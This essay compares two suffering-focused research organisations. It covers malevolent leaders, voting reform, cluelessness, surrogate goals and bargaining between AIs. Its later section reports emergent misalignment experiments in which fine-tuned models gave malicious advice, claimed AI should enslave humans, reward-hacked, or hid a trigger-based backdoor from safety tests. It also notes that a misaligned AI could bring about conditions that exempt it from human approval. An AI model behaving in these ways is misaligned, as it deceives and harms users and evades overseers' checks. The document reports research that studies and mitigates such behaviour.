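Everyone has these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" only if they have very high levels of at least some of them.

They point out that such people often rise to power, partly because several of the traits go with a craving for it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were responsible for some of the worst atrocities in history, all seem to have had these traits. They argue that a similar leader in future could make war more likely, take reckless risks with AI or issue threats that others would not. In the worst case, a sadistic dictator with advanced AI and a way to live indefinitely might rule forever, with nobody left to intervene.

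One objection is that instability and extremist ideology cause atrocities, and that cruel leaders merely benefit from them. Althaus and Baumann accept that ideology has probably mattered more than personality, but point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm. They also argue that millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies, so extra work on personality may achieve more than extra work on ideology. The Soviet comparison is some evidence for their view, but the three leaders ruled in different circumstances. Althaus and Baumann also admit that historians may notice malevolent traits more readily in leaders who did great harm.

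Althaus and Baumann mainly propose developing tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat, and using them when selecting leaders. Questionnaires are easy to cheat, and the most dangerous people may have the self-control to hide their traits for years. Former colleagues could give evidence, but a skilled manipulator may have charmed them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, though they expect this to require substantial scientific progress.

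Even an accurate test for malevolence would make many mistakes if few candidates were malevolent. Suppose 2% of them are, roughly the rate of psychopathy in the general population, and a test flags 90% of these and 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 candidates, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so almost three-quarters of those flagged would not be malevolent. If 10% of the candidates were malevolent, as might happen if ruthless people seek power more often, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 45. In either case, a flag would be a better reason for further investigation than for automatic exclusion. Althaus and Baumann also worry that governments might use such tests to label their opponents as psychopaths.

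Some of Althaus and Baumann's other ideas depend on future technology. If anyone learns to copy human brains onto computers, screening the first people to be copied could prevent malevolent minds from shaping what follows. If parents begin selecting embryos for personality, selecting against extreme malevolence might reduce the number of dangerous people. But they warn that a regime could use the same methods to select for obedience, and they consider public advocacy of genetic selection premature.

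The main weakness of the whole programme is tractability. Althaus and Baumann report that no established treatment for malevolence exists, and they expect good tests to be difficult and expensive to develop. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially among the best to work on, but knows of fewer high-impact opportunities than in its top priority areas. Investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers need no scientific breakthrough and may be more practical, although voters do not always care about what journalists uncover.

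Later work has focused on measurement and sadism. EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* collects several posts on measuring malevolence, including one that gives reasons for optimism. Questionnaire data suggest that malevolent wishes are not rare. Among more than 37,000 respondents, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they themselves had to suffer too. Agreeing with a statement online is very different from acting on it, so this figure does not show how many people would be dangerous in power.

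Some researchers now define sadism more broadly, as wanting there to be more suffering for its own sake. This definition covers a ruler who believes that defeated enemies deserve torment but takes no pleasure in it. It also extends the research to punishment and revenge, which matters because those motives can appeal to people who would find ordinary sadism repulsive. Drawing attention to these motives might spread them, and nobody yet knows how large this effect is.

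### Politics

A society that can discuss problems calmly and compromise should be better at dealing with whatever threats arise, and less likely to slide into severe conflict, so the case for political reform does not depend on any particular forecast. The main question is whether anyone can bring about such improvements with a reasonable amount of money and effort. CRS asks whether the area is "too intractable, risky, and crowded".

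Voting reform shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose 40% of voters prefer candidate A, 35% prefer B and 25% prefer C, a moderate. If each voter can choose only one candidate, A wins. Under approval voting, each voter can support as many candidates as they like. If half of A's supporters (20% of all voters) and most of B's (30%) also approve of C, then C wins with 75%. Candidates would have more reason to appeal to their opponents' voters, which might reduce polarisation. But voters who fear helping a rival may approve only their favourite, and A would then still win.

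*Citizens' assemblies* bring together people selected by lot to discuss a policy. Selection by lot, or *sortition*, is also relevant to the problem of malevolent leaders. Althaus and Baumann note that it makes officeholders as likely to be malevolent as the general population, which is an improvement if elections favour the ruthless. If 2% of people are malevolent, an assembly of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one malevolent member, but almost no chance of a malevolent majority. The remaining danger is that a single persuasive member, or whoever chooses the agenda and the expert witnesses, could manipulate the assembly. A good selection procedure might also keep out more malevolent people than random selection does.

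The list also mentions compulsory voting and public service broadcasting as possible remedies for polarisation. CRS asks whether any of these proposals works but does not choose between them.

In *Reasoned Politics* (2022), Vinding proposes that people argue about such choices by first clarifying the values they want politics to serve and then using evidence to find the policies that serve them best. Separating these steps can show whether opponents disagree about goals or only about means. It cannot remove a conflict of values, and politicians who gain from tribal loyalty have little reason to cooperate. Vinding also recommends judging policies by *proxies*, measurable conditions that tend to go with less future suffering, because nobody can measure the distant effects directly.

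The political interests of animals are harder to represent because animals cannot vote or take part in an assembly. A parliament could appoint an official to speak for them or require an assessment of how each new law would affect them. But an official without voting power might be easy to ignore, and one with real power would need support from humans, whose interests sometimes conflict with those of animals. Fewer people probably work on this than on most political issues, so it is a more natural focus for CRS than the general promotion of democracy, which Althaus and Baumann consider valuable but already crowded.

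### Acting without knowing the long-term effects

All four areas share the problem of *cluelessness*, the inability to tell whether an action's long-term effects are good or bad on balance. For example, greater political cooperation might prevent wars but might also speed up the settlement of space.

Suppose a project is sure to prevent 1,000 units of suffering soon, and will later either prevent or cause another million. If the two long-term outcomes were equally likely, they would cancel out and the project would be worthwhile. But suppose the evidence only shows that the chance of the good outcome is between 49% and 51%. The expected long-term effect could then be anything from 20,000 units more suffering to 20,000 units less. The near-term benefit is too small to determine whether the project is worthwhile, and a more precise probability would be a guess.

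Vinding's 2025 reply is that people who want to reduce suffering should cultivate widely respected virtues such as honesty and compassion, which generally lead to better outcomes than the corresponding vices. This guides them when they cannot calculate the consequences of their actions, and it rules out fraud or violence justified by a speculative forecast. But virtue alone does not determine whether a donor should support animal advocacy or AI governance. The evidence that virtues lead to better outcomes also comes from the past, so it offers limited reassurance about effects millions of years from now.

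Ajantaival's answer is more specific about projects. People would pursue *positive common-ground proxies* instead of the abstract goal of reducing s-risks. These are constructive, more measurable goals that people with other priorities also support, such as greater cooperation, more concern for suffering and safeguards against malevolent leaders. Such goals make it easier to find allies and stay motivated, and they may do good even if the forecasts about s-risks are wrong. It is still unclear how anyone could confirm that a proxy is connected to less suffering in the distant future. Wide support for cooperation, for example, does not prove that its long-term effects are good.

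*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin and colleagues, proposes a more radical response, which is to set aside the effects a person is clueless about and decide based on the rest. In the example above, the person would ignore the uncertain million and support the project because it prevents 1,000 units of suffering soon. The paper concludes in favour of near-term priorities, which would undermine much of the case for CRS's long-term focus, but not the case for helping animals now.

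The difficulty is deciding which effects to set aside together. Suppose an action prevents 10 units of suffering today but also affects two distant populations. It shifts a large but unknown amount of suffering from one to the other, in an unknown direction, and adds 10 units to each. If we consider the populations separately, each might end up much better or much worse off, so someone who sets both aside would act. If we consider them together, the shift cancels out and leaves 20 extra units of suffering, which outweigh the 10 prevented today, so the person should not act. Anyone who uses bracketing to choose between near-term and long-term work therefore needs a reason for grouping the effects one way rather than the other.

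## How the list compares with the Center on Long-Term Risk's agendas

Several questions on the CRS list also appear, almost word for word, in *Open Research Questions*, an older list by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Both organisations ask how a defender of *antifrustrationism* could answer critics. Antifrustrationism is the philosopher Christoph Fehige's view that a frustrated preference is bad, while a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference, and the two lists describe it in nearly the same words. Both organisations also ask what fraction of people hold suffering-focused views, and what follows if someone would accept "1 day of torture in exchange for living 10 extra happy years".

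CLR gave all three questions a priority of 8/10. CRS kept the questions but dropped the scores, in line with its preference for open-ended research. CLR also scored four broad topics:

| Topic | Priority | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering from controlled and uncontrolled AI | 10/10 | Would AIs run many simulations for scientific purposes? |
| Suffering-focused ethics | 8/10 | What do suffering-focused views imply in practice? |
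| AI takeoff scenarios | 6/10 | How likely is a single AI to improve itself so fast that it takes over the world? |
| Anthropic reasoning (drawing conclusions from when and where we find ourselves) | 4/10 | If our time seems unusually influential, is the far future less likely to happen than we think? |

Many other topics, from wild animals to possible suffering in fundamental physics, had no score. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *More research questions on suffering-focused ethics* gives value lexicality only 6/10. CRS has four bullets on lexicality and one on antifrustrationism, so a student who followed CLR's scores would start with a different topic from one who went by the number of CRS bullets. CLR gives no reasons for the individual scores, so it is hard to say which order is better.

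The CRS list has no direct counterpart to CLR's top question, which was whether AI under human control would cause more or less suffering than AI that escapes control. CRS asks what form AI will take and where most suffering will come from, but not how the form of AI affects the main sources of suffering.

### From a broad list to two agendas

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since narrowed its work a great deal. In its 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, it looked for technical and governance measures to prevent conflict between transformative AI systems. One argument for this focus is that an AI indifferent to people has little reason to make them suffer, whereas one trying to extract concessions has a reason to threaten whatever its target would find most terrible, and may have to carry out the threat.

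*Priority areas*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) first published in August 2020, still included malevolent people and welcomed work on subjects as remote as infinite ethics and extraterrestrials. By the time of its *2025 Plans*, CLR aimed to become known as a leader in one area of research. It considered three areas and chose the personas of language models. The other two were AI assistants for research on strategy, and the behaviour of AI systems in long interactions with each other.

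According to its *Research* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk now does most of its work under two agendas. One is about *model personas*, which are bundles of correlated traits, such as helpfulness or spite, that a language model displays. The other is about *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies.

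### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by CLR researcher DiGiovanni, starts from the possibility that AIs will be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot. Suppose two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. An AI could promise in advance to give way if the demands clash, but it might fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

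One remedy is for the AIs to make the same demands as before, but agree that if the demands clash, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the resource is worth 100 and a real war would destroy so much that each AI could expect only 10. In the simulation, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything.

| Demands | Expected payoffs without the agreement | Expected payoffs with the agreement |
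|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 60 and 60 | 10 and 10 | 50 and 50 |

The improvement counts as "safe" because neither AI does worse in either row. The AIs don't have to agree on a fair way to divide the resource, which even very advanced systems might fail to do. Formally, let *p* be the strategies the agents would otherwise have used, *f*(*p*) the changed strategies, and *u<sub>i</sub>* the payoff to agent *i*. The change *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if *u<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) for every agent *i* and every *p* under consideration.

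A *surrogate goal* is meant to make threats less harmful. Suppose an AI called A cares about simulated minds, and another called B threatens to torture them unless A hands something over. A could build a successor that also dislikes something harmless, such as B arranging rocks on an empty moon in a certain pattern. The successor would give in to a threat to arrange the rocks as readily as to a threat of torture.

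B will then make the threat it would lose less by carrying out. Suppose B gains 20 if A gives in, which A does 70% of the time. If B would lose 10 by carrying out the torture, its expected gain from threatening it is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. If B would lose only 9 by arranging the rocks, its expected gain from that threat is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 9 = 11.3, so it will threaten that instead. A gives in as often as before, but when it refuses, B arranges the rocks, which causes no suffering.

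Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea behind surrogate goals in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann, who later co-founded CRS, published the first blog post about it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goals". Oesterheld then developed a more general and rigorous version called safe Pareto improvements. CRS's list still includes the question of what the main barriers to surrogate goals are, which CLR's agenda partly answers.

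One barrier is that agents may demand more when conflict is less destructive. In the example above, an AI that fears a real war might demand only 40. If a clash under the agreement brings it an expected 50, it may as well demand 60. An opponent that was already demanding 60 would then get 50 instead of 60, and would have done better to refuse the agreement. Each side will therefore want to know that its own participation does not change the other's demands, a condition DiGiovanni calls *participation independence*.

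An AI might also worry that AIs that stay out of such agreements will bargain harder against those that join. The AIs might prefer different improvements, such as a simulated war or a coin toss, and come into conflict over which to use. In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and two colleagues gave conditions under which agents avoid all these problems. But their result assumes that the agents commit independently, hold certain beliefs about those who opt out, and can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances. CLR is now trying to find out how many of these assumptions it can relax.

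Early decisions could also rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could no longer get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. That may be too optimistic, since a misaligned AI could gain from bringing about the conditions for the exception.

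DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without CLR's help, which limits how much the agenda can achieve. If the chance of this were 90%, even perfectly successful work would matter in only 10% of cases. DiGiovanni still argues that the stakes are high enough to justify the effort, and that nobody knows whether general progress in AI will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. CLR researchers have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. They plan to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments too readily, and to ask AI companies for low-effort measures that preserve the option of using safe Pareto improvements later.

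### Malice in language models

CRS asks whether malevolent traits could arise in AI systems, and how developers could adapt learning algorithms to prevent this. This question has become central in the *Model Persona Research Agenda* of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR used to focus on measuring dangerous traits, especially those that could lead to suffering through conflict. It now wants to understand how these traits emerge and how to steer them, and it gives more attention to spite, sadism and punitiveness outside conflict. CLR would much rather a misaligned AI were indifferent than malicious, because a malicious AI could bring about something worse than the loss of everything valuable.

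Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues, whose 2026 paper in *Nature* is among the Center on Long-Term Risk's publications, ran the best-known experiments in this area. They gave language models extra training on the narrow task of writing insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. Afterward, some of the models' answers to prompts unrelated to coding contained malicious advice, deception or claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It occurred in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, in as many as 50% of cases, though all the retrained models behaved well some of the time.

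The team's original 2025 paper included several controls. In one, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Insecure code alone did not have the effect, which suggests that the models learned something about the character of an assistant who secretly writes bad code. The models also behaved differently from "jailbroken" ones, which accept harmful requests, so the cause is not simply a loss of inhibition. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. These models became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a safety test without it would have missed the problem.

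Later work found that the training data need not be harmful. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) on harmless tasks such as writing poetry. The model then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment listed among CLR's publications, the training data only expressed unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture, yet GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average. CLR's explanation is that models learn from their original training data which traits tend to go together, so strengthening one trait also strengthens others associated with it.

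Daniel Tan and colleagues published a simple remedy called *inoculation prompting* in 2025. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model. In a toy example, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. This probably happened because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

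The technique also reduced emergent misalignment, and the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that Anthropic found it effective against the kind that comes from reward hacking. But in 2026, Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reported that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and that the wanted trait becomes weaker under ordinary prompts. They got better results by leaving the instruction off examples they were confident were safe, and training on these with a variety of other prompts. Knowing that 5% of the data was safe was enough if those examples were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training, though developers would still need a reliable way to identify them.

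The answer to CRS's question is yes, at least for behaviour, because models can act maliciously without being trained to be malicious. But recommending poison in one conversation and being helpful in the next does not show that a model has a motive to cause suffering for its own sake. To cause an s-risk, a malicious motive would also have to be stable, survive later training and belong to a system with enormous power, and these experiments did not test for any of those conditions.

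In unpublished work that bears more directly on spite, CLR also examined whether models become spiteful after training on *constant-sum games*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player who wants to win and a player who wants the opponent to lose will act identically in such a game, so the training rewards both equally. But in a game where a player could choose either 5 points each or 4 points for itself and none for its opponent, only the spiteful player would choose the 4.

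### Two small organisations and their views of AI

| | CRS | CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ethics, macrostrategy and interventions, including animals and politics | Worst-case risks from advanced AI |
| Methods | Mostly essays and books | Experiments on language models, game theory, research on strategy |
| Audience | Effective altruists, animal advocates and a wider public | AI companies, AI safety institutes and AI safety researchers |
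| Funding | Individual donors | Individual and institutional donors |

CRS has usually had a budget of around $125,000 a year, and it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026, according to *Why Donate to the Center for Reducing Suffering?*. At that time it had seven people, equivalent to about five full-time staff. A late 2026 appeal for funds, alongside CRS's *Essay contest*, gives a full-time equivalent of about three.

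CLR operates on a larger scale than CRS. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives a fundraising target of $400,000 towards its 2026 budget, twice what CRS expected to spend in total. CLR also planned to hire three to five people, about the size of the whole CRS staff. Its *Transparency* page lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among its institutional donors. Money probably explains some of the difference in method, because experiments on language models need engineers and computing power.

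The organisations differ most over AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is agnostic about how to influence transformative AI because it is uncertain whether, when and in what form such systems will emerge. CRS's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* sets out both sides. AI could lock in harmful values, intensify conflict or lead to artificial minds that suffer. But many experts doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, a small group may have little influence over such a competitive industry, and even progress on alignment could make AI easier to misuse. CRS suggests taking AI seriously without making it the dominant focus, and favours building a field of researchers who could act more directly later.

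The best argument for this position is that CLR's two agendas leave out a lot of possible suffering. An AI that has no malice and never gets into a conflict could still run factory farms efficiently for its owners. Research on ethics and politics would also keep much of its value if forecasts about AI were wrong.

CLR's best argument is that a movement that slowly builds its capacity could be ready too late if AI companies settle the values and commitments of very powerful systems within a few years. A small organisation is also more likely to be heard if it is an expert in something AI companies already care about. OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up the research on emergent misalignment, which is encouraging. CLR also says that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely, and it chose to study personas partly as a hedge, because the lessons might apply to many scenarios.

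Progress in AI has weakened the reasons CRS gives for its agnosticism. CRS itself mentions work by the research organisation METR suggesting that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is now hard to justify holding back on the grounds that transformative AI might never arrive, and uncertainty about exactly when it will arrive is no reason to wait if it could be soon.

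But someone who knew the exact date could still be unsure which interventions would reduce suffering. Better alignment, for example, might prevent a malicious AI from taking over, or it might give a cruel government a more obedient tool. So CRS can reasonably remain undecided about methods, but it has much less reason to doubt that AI deserves much of its attention. Its plans to hire researchers in AI or space governance suggest that it is already shifting its attention toward AI.

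The two organisations have also been close in practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed Baumann as a trustee on its December 2021 *Transparency* page, and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) refers readers of its list to CLR's research agenda for details on conflict between AI systems. Both want more cooperation between powerful agents. CRS also asks whether a better understanding of game theory could backfire. DiGiovanni answers that safe Pareto improvements of the kinds described above leave each side's demands unchanged, so they should neither provoke conflict nor make anyone easier to exploit. This holds only if the prospect of using them doesn't lead either side to demand more.

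Surrogate goals might even make moral advocacy safer, because they could deflect the threats that wider moral concern invites without weakening that concern. However, DiGiovanni warns that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.
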